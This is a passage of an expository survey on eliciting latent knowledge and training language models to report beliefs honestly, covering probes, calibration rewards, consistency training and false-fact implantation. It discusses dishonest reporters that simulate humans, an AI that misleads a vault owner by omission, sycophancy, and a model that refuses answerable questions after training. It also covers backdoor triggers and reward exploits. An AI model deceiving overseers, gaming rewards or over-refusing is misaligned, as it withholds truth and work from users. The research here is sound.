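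Even when the names of variables are shared, the honest answer still depends on how a variable's values are divided. Suppose the agent gives 0.40 to a clear sky, 0.35 to a partly cloudy one and 0.25 to an overcast one. The honest answer is "clear" if those are the three options, but "cloudy", with a probability of 0.60, if the only options are "clear" and "cloudy". The agent's credences are the same in both cases, as in the example of Susie's lottery.

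### Contrast-consistent search

Another approach is to look for a model's knowledge in its activations without using human labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed an early method of this kind, contrast-consistent search, which relies on a claim and its negation having opposite truth values.

The researcher takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model processes both texts. After adjusting the activations to remove the general difference between texts that end in "Yes" and texts that end in "No", a probe assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimizes the sum of a consistency term and a confidence term, averaged over many questions:

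consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term penalizes the probe unless at least one probability is close to 0.

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
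| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first and last rows have the same total, although the first favors the answer that cats are mammals and the last favors the answer that they aren't. The method can sort answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling gave the higher accuracy on the test questions.

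Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a classifier trained on correct labels. The method did best when the model's answers were misleading. A prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on its activations rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was evidence that a model's activations can contain correct information that is missing from its answers.

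### Other features with the same structure

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can satisfy these two terms by tracking almost any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the total is zero for every question. This proves that a probe can score perfectly while tracking the wrong property, but not that training will find such a probe.

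Their experiments showed that training sometimes does. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about whether film reviews were positive. Many of the probes identified the added word perfectly, while their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In a more realistic test, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that these probes might have detected only whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer, rather than what she believed.

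The consistency term may also have contributed little to the original results. A standard statistical method made similar predictions by finding the direction in which the activations vary most, without using consistency.

### Adding paraphrase and entailment

Checking a claim against its negation is a weak test, and the views about propositions suggest stronger ones. If the only requirement is that a claim and its negation get opposite truth values, there are 16 ways to label these four claims as true or false: "Paris is the capital of France", "France's capital is Paris", "Lyon is the capital of France" and "France has a capital".

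If paraphrases must have the same label, 8 labelings remain. This requirement would rule out labeling statements by whether they have an even number of letters, or by most other properties of their wording. If "France has a capital" must also be true whenever either city is the capital, 5 remain. Adding that a country has only one capital leaves 4, in which the capital is Paris, the capital is Lyon, the capital is some other city, or France has no capital.

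Entailment also helps identify which group is true. Reversing all the correct labels would label "Lyon is the capital of France" true and "France has a capital" false, which the entailment rule forbids. Burns and colleagues suggest using claims joined by "and" for the same purpose.

But logic can't determine which of the four remaining labelings is correct, and one of them fits a person who thinks the capital is Lyon. A person fooled by the vault's camera also consistently believes that the diamond is in the vault, that the vault isn't empty, and that the thief failed to empty it. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many groups and famous people, because this helps predict what those people write. Any of these sets of beliefs might pass the added tests. Burns once hoped there would be few enough such sets for researchers to examine each one, but Farquhar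 and colleagues expect there to be many.

Real people are inconsistent, so strict enough consistency tests might reject an accurate simulation of one. But the same tests could also reject the model's own confidence, since some models give a claim and its negation probabilities that don't add up to 1. The simulated opinions of a consistent person might pass more easily than the model's own.

Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing a reporter's answers across situations. If two break-ins are nearly identical but the tampering is obvious in only one video, a reporter that mentions tampering only for that video is probably simulating a human. They suspect a dishonest reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent across such pairs, though they admit their argument isn't conclusive.

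### Unsupervised elicitation

Later work uses consistency to produce labels for training a model. In Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the researchers search for a set of true-or-false labels that maximizes

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of inconsistencies)

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives each label after seeing all the other labeled examples, and α sets its weight in the score. Marking every claim "true" would be very predictable, so the search also penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one mathematics problem as true. The search starts with a few random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and usually keeps changes that raise the score. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

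On TruthfulQA and on checking solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, this method worked as well as training on correct labels. In another test, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Human judges were right 60% of the time and the model 80%, which again matched training on correct labels.

These results should reassure anyone worried about human simulators. A model that reproduced the judges' guesses about the blog posts would, like them, have been right about 60% of the time. Copying popular misconceptions would have lowered the score on TruthfulQA.

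The method depends on the right concept being natural to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method's labels were no more accurate than chance, as they had expected. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why such methods work. It treats coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviors, so the most coherent set is also the one with the shortest description under the pretrained model. This favors labels that fit what the model has learned. Those labels will often be true, but a widespread false belief may also have a short description.

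Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether these methods still work on less convenient data. Using Llama 3.1 models, they compared several methods, including contrast-consistent search, a method similar to Wen and colleagues' search that takes less compute, and a probe trained only on which of two numbers is larger. None performed reliably on any of the three challenges.

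One challenge was data in which some other feature is more prominent than truth. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Another was training data made up almost entirely of one kind of example, as when a method has to spot malicious computer commands but nearly all the available ones are safe. The last challenge mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, which should have received middling scores because the model had no clear answer to them. Combining several methods helped only partly.

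*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), an earlier attempt to deal with prominent features, grouped similar activations and adjusted each group separately before searching for a feature that represents truth. Methods like this may remove some distracting features, but they don't identify which of the remaining ones is the model's own belief.

### Reading propositions from activations

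Propositional probes are more direct. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) gave models texts such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Their probes identify the people and jobs from the activations for individual words, then match each person to a job using a part of the activations in which "Greg" resembles "nurse" but not "physicist". This produces a list of propositions such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

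The researchers trained the probes on simple sentences, but the probes also worked when the same information appeared in a short story or in Spanish. We would expect this on the paraphrase view, since texts with very different wording produced the same proposition. The probes' outputs also stayed faithful to the text in three settings where the models' answers did not: when the text contained instructions meant to hijack the model, when the model had been trained to misbehave after a trigger, and when gender stereotypes influenced its answers.

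These results suggest that a model can represent a situation correctly and still describe it wrongly, which makes eliciting latent knowledge worthwhile. But Feng and colleagues, too, decided which distinctions to look for before they looked inside the model, by fixing a list of relations and possible values. The texts also stated the facts, so anyone could check the probes' results. To use such a probe on the vault, someone would have to train it on examples of tampering that people had identified. It might then learn to detect tampering in general, or only the kinds that people notice.

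## Training models to be honest

Researchers use truth probes to look for a model's beliefs after training. Developers could instead reward the model during training for reporting its beliefs honestly, but they have to decide whether to reward the probability it gives to one sentence, the answer it gives in any wording, or a body of claims together with their consequences. A model trained only to accept the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" might still answer "Sydney" when asked which city is Australia's capital, or tell a tourist to visit Sydney to see the national parliament.

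### A reward for stated confidence

When developers train models to reason, they usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after its answer, and they subtract a penalty known as the Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

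Suppose that 80% of a model's claims on some subject are true. If it reports 0.8 for each, its expected penalty is

0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16

If a model reports a confidence of 0.5 in a claim, a squared-error penalty is 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. In general, if the claim has probability p of being true and the model reports confidence q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p.

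A model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of 0, but it would give up any chance of the point for a right answer. With q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, while a certainly wrong one earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and reports its true probability. This doesn't hold for every penalty that favors accurate probabilities. With the logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 20% chance of being right would earn −0.30 on average, so the model would do better to give a certainly wrong answer and earn 0.

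Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. Its stated confidence then had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training with the ordinary reward, and its accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). The improvement carried over to six sets of questions on other subjects, where the error was 0.21 instead of 0.46, but 0.21 is still large.

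On HotpotQA, the reward depended on software that marked an answer right only if it matched the answer key as a string. If the key is "Paris" and the model answers "the city of Paris" with 0.95 confidence, it gets no point and loses 0.90. Strictly speaking, the model learns to predict whether its wording will match the key, rather than whether its answer is true. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that a reward based on shared words worked better than exact matching because it tolerates different phrasings of an answer.

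RLCR also made confidence more coherent. When the model gave several rival answers to a HotpotQA question, its confidences in them added up to about 1. On unfamiliar questions they often added up to more than 1, though the excess was smaller than after ordinary training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward on Llama-3.1-8B and found that stated confidence still varied widely among responses that gave the same answer. The Brier penalty favors equal confidence for such responses, since they are equally likely to be right, but it scores each response separately, without comparing them.

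### Agreement between two wordings

A trainer could make the comparison directly by asking about a claim in two wordings and adding a penalty of (q₁ − q₂)² for any difference between the model's confidences, q₁ and q₂. The table shows both penalties for claims that are true 80% of the time.

| Confidence, first wording | Confidence, second wording | Disagreement penalty | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
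| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The disagreement penalty is zero whether a model reports 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 for both wordings, even though 0.2 is badly wrong. Agreement alone therefore doesn't make the reports accurate. A model that reports 0.9 for one wording and 0.7 for the other is inconsistent, but its total penalty of 0.21 is lower than the 0.25 for reporting 0.5 for both.

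The disagreement penalty is still useful because a trainer can apply it to questions whose answers nobody has checked. It can also improve accuracy when another part of the training favors correct answers. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, adding a term for agreement across paraphrased instructions made a vision-language model's scores more consistent and more accurate.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models on groups of related answers rather than one answer at a time. In their view, sensitivity to paraphrase, failures of inference and miscalibration are all failures of consistency. They recommend training for an ordinary objective, such as helpfulness, as well as consistency, since a model might otherwise avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to say much.

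A related problem has already occurred with a method called Rewarding Doubt, which rewards only the stated confidence. Yu, Niu and colleagues report that a version of Mistral-7B trained this way declined to answer 27.6% of the questions in a dataset it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy there was 19%, compared with 42% for the original model, so it probably refused many questions it could have answered.

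Consistency training also requires a correct rule for which answers are consistent. One example rule from Pres and colleagues requires opposite verdicts on any two claims that contradict each other. This is right for a claim and its negation, but the rule would penalize a model for correctly rejecting both "Lyon is the capital of France" and "Marseille is the capital of France", which contradict each other but are both false.

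### Training on the model's own answers

Trainers can also make a model consistent without judging whether its answers are true. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes a common procedure. The model answers a plain question, then the trainers add an irrelevant cue, such as a user's guess, and train the model to give the same answer. Another version pushes the model's activations on the altered prompt toward its activations on the plain one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues found that both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt a user's mistaken beliefs.

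This procedure can preserve mistakes as well as correct answers. If a model answers "Sydney" to the plain question about Australia's capital, the training teaches it to keep answering "Sydney" when a user suggests Canberra. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) showed that such training can make existing bad behavior worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

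Training a model to be consistent can also make it ignore information that should matter. One of Africa and Mani's prompts includes a user's belief that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14. The model should ignore this, because it can calculate that the answer is 7. But if a user says "I think the bridge is closed, because I'm standing in front of the barrier", the model should take the remark seriously. Trainers have to check whether two prompts differ in evidence or only in wording before they reward a model for ignoring the difference. Pres and colleagues consider it an open question when consistency makes models more reliable and when it makes them too rigid.

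Faulty paraphrases cause a similar problem. The paraphraser that Yu and colleagues built for "Hallucination-R1" preserved the meaning of TruthfulQA questions in only 87% of its paraphrases, according to their judge. Unless trainers filter out the paraphrases that changed the meaning, they will reward a model for giving the same answer to different questions. With suitable paraphrases, the benefit of training can carry over to new wordings. The Qwen3-8B model, for example, became more consistent on reworded questions, apparently without learning new facts.

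### Rewarding agreement only between right answers

Yu, Niu and colleagues tried to avoid consistent falsehood by making the reward for agreement depend on whether an answer is right. The model answers each question eight times, and a judge groups the answers by meaning. A right answer earns a point plus the share of the other answers that agree with it. A wrong answer earns only the share that disagree with it. (The weight on this second part of the reward rises during training.)

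Suppose three answers are "Canberra" and five are "Sydney". Each "Canberra" agrees with two of the other seven answers and earns 1 + 2/7, or 1.29. Each "Sydney" disagrees with three of the other seven and earns 3/7, or 0.43. If the five wrong answers were five different cities, each would earn 1.

After this training, the researchers calculated confidence from semantic entropy. For Llama, the average calibration error over four sets of questions fell from 0.173 to 0.108, and the AUROC rose from 0.747 to 0.834. Only one of the four sets came from the same source as the training questions, so the improvement wasn't limited to familiar material. Without the reward point for a right answer, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 0.19 to about 0.03, because a model that is usually wrong can get most of the reward by giving eight different wrong answers.

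It is less clear that this makes a model honest. If a model firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the reward favors naming other cities that the model thinks are wrong. Users then get a better warning that the answer is unreliable, but they learn less about what the model believes.

### Matching words to internal confidence

A model's reported confidence can match its internal confidence without matching its accuracy. Suppose that for each question on some subject, a model gives the same answer in nine out of ten samples, but only 30% of those answers are right. The Brier reward would train it to report 0.3. A reward for matching its internal confidence, measured by agreement among samples, would train it to report 0.9. If that agreement measures its credence, 0.9 is the honest report, although 0.3 is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the answer.

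Yu, Niu and colleagues describe two methods, FUT and RLMF, for training a model's stated confidence or hedging phrases to match how much its sampled answers agree. This training requires phrases like "I think" to keep a fairly steady meaning. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether such phrases do so in 13 models without this special training, using 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by the share of its other sampled responses that didn't contradict it. If 3 of 10 further responses contradict "I think the bridge opened in 1932", the confidence is 0.7. They defined the meaning of "I think" for a model on a given task as the average confidence over all the sentences containing it.

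This allows a model to use "perhaps" differently from people, as long as it is consistent. The models were fairly consistent within one task. Using a phrase's meaning on some questions to predict confidence on others gave average errors of 0.08 to 0.16. They were less consistent across tasks, with errors of 0.12 to 0.29, and GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The models tended to rank the phrases in a similar order on different tasks, but partly because sentences without any hedge had a stable place in the ranking. Leaving those sentences out reduced Qwen3-32B's average rank correlation from 0.88 to 0.27.

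A trainer who teaches a model to write "I think" at 70% confidence on trivia questions therefore can't assume the phrase will mean 70% on medical ones. Liu and Cohan's results don't rule out fixing this through training, but a convincing test would have to include tasks the model wasn't trained on.

### Training on consequences

None of these rewards directly covers what follows from a claim. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method that does. The entailment closure of a set of claims is infinite, so the method uses a small part of it. The model writes a claim, some of its consequences and some claims that contradict it, then estimates the probability that each is true. The researchers choose the most probable set of true-or-false labels in which a true claim has only true consequences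 and false contradictions, and train the model on the result.

In one example from the paper, the original claim is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom". Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to this claim, 0.2 to its consequence that the UK is famous for country music, and 0.9 to the contradictory claim that country music originated in the United States. If the original claim is true, the consequence must be true and the contradictory claim false, which scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the original claim is false, the best combination labels the consequence false and the contradictory claim true, which scores 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The method therefore labels the original claim false, even though the model gave it a probability of 0.6 when evaluating it alone.

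This method raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on a set of factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5% without human labels. Without the logical check, accuracy reached only 77.5%. Another test used pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as that the actor Zendaya grew up in the US and that she grew up in Scotland. The share of pairs in which the model called both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. But training on the original claims alone reduced it to 20.4%, so adding both consequences and contradictions improved coherence only slightly more on this test.

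Deductive closure training made some trained facts easier for the model to use in new ways. After ordinary training on sentences that named a celebrity's parent, the model answered 2.2% of the reversed questions, which asked for the child, compared with 48.3% after deductive closure training. The improvement was much smaller for facts that paired a person with a description, reaching 10.7% in one direction and 15.7% in the other. In another test, the model learned ten new facts and had to combine them with other knowledge. It got 41.7% of the questions right with the best version of the method and 0.7% after ordinary training. With 1,000 new facts, the best result was 15.4%.

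The method trains the model on written-out consequences, some of which may have been close to the test questions. These gains therefore don't show that the model learned to draw consequences that its training left out.

Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their method improves a model's answer to a question under two conditions. The model's answers to the related questions it starts from must usually be right, and a right starting answer must help enough with the new question. For example, if the starting answers are right at least 80% of the time and the model has a 40% chance of answering the new question correctly, seeing a correct starting answer must raise that chance to at least 50% (0.40/0.80) on average. The proof doesn't cover a model that is mostly wrong about a subject. The researchers warn that someone could use the method to teach a model a consistent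 set of falsehoods.

This method conflicts somewhat with calibration because it turns probabilities into firm labels. A claim with a probability of 0.7 can become training text just as one with a probability of 0.99 can. The researchers suggest a version that keeps the probabilities but didn't test it. Pres and colleagues now treat deductive closure training as one case of their general approach, which can apply graded penalties for inconsistency. Wen and colleagues' search for mutually predictable labels, described earlier, also labels many claims together before training on them.

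### How far an implanted fact spreads

Researchers can test how much training on a claim changes a model's answers to related questions by using a false claim, since the model is unlikely to have learned its consequences elsewhere. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true, mixed with ordinary web text. They then gave the model tasks that depended indirectly on the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

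The trained models usually relied on the false fact in these tasks, though less often when it contradicted basic knowledge. By contrast, a method that edits individual associations inside the model often implanted only one aspect of a fact.

The most useful comparison for the views about propositions is the one in which Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of a description of the false fact. The model did about as well on direct questions, but much worse on questions about the fact's implications. So what it learned carried over easily to new wordings, as the paraphrase view would lead us to expect, but carried over well to the implications only when the training text was varied. Even then, the model may have learned some of the implications directly from the documents.

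Some implanted beliefs also depended on the task. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This looks like fragmentation, and a trainer who tested only the physics problems would have missed it.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model, Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever fact appears inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact in the tag, and tested it on new facts. One false fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas. The model then had to estimate the elevation of Canada's capital.

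A response counted as belief only if it relied on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. For most kinds of fact, the trained model also drew implications nearly as often as models trained on that one fact, but it gave up its claims more easily when a user challenged them.

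Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for relying on a fact without citing the prompt. They acknowledge that this might teach it to hide the source without believing the fact any more deeply. To check, they measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in its internal activations. These words were no more prominent for a false fact in the tag than for a true one, which is some evidence that the model wasn't internally representing the false fact as untrue.

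Before honesty training, a model's agreement across paraphrases of a claim is evidence that its answers reflect a single belief. Rewarding that agreement weakens the evidence, because the model may have learned only to produce it. Trainers therefore need tests that they never use as rewards, such as the model's choices in tasks that depend on the claim.

### Whether honesty includes consequences

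Akyürek and colleagues say a model must satisfy deductive closure to be truthful, which means that if it gives high probability to a claim, it must also give high probability to everything the claim implies. For MASK, Ren and colleagues define lying much more narrowly, as asserting something contrary to what the model believes in order to deceive. A model that fails to work out that 2,021 is composite violates deductive closure but hasn't lied under the MASK definition.

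The best argument for requiring more of a model than not asserting falsehoods is that it can always meet that standard by staying silent. Suppose the AI guarding the diamond knows that a thief has taken it and faked the video. If the AI reports only that "the camera shows a diamond on the pedestal", it asserts nothing false, but it doesn't tell the vault's owner that the diamond is gone. If the AI were rewarded only for avoiding false statements, it would be rewarded for this report, and also for refusing to answer.

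It is hard to say where a model's duty to state the consequences of its claims would end. Every claim has infinitely many consequences, and most are useless. Limiting the duty to obvious ones doesn't solve the problem, because a chain of obvious steps can lead to a conclusion that is far from obvious, as Elga and Rayo show in their argument about long proofs. Rewarding models for volunteering consequences could also produce long answers full of trivial claims. Even Pres and colleagues, who want much more training for consistency, don't think models should be perfectly consistent.

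A workable compromise is to require a model to acknowledge easy consequences of its beliefs when asked about them. The AI would then have to answer "no" to "Is the diamond still in the vault?", and a trainer could test this with a limited set of questions. But this standard wouldn't protect an owner who sees the diamond on the screen and has no reason to ask.
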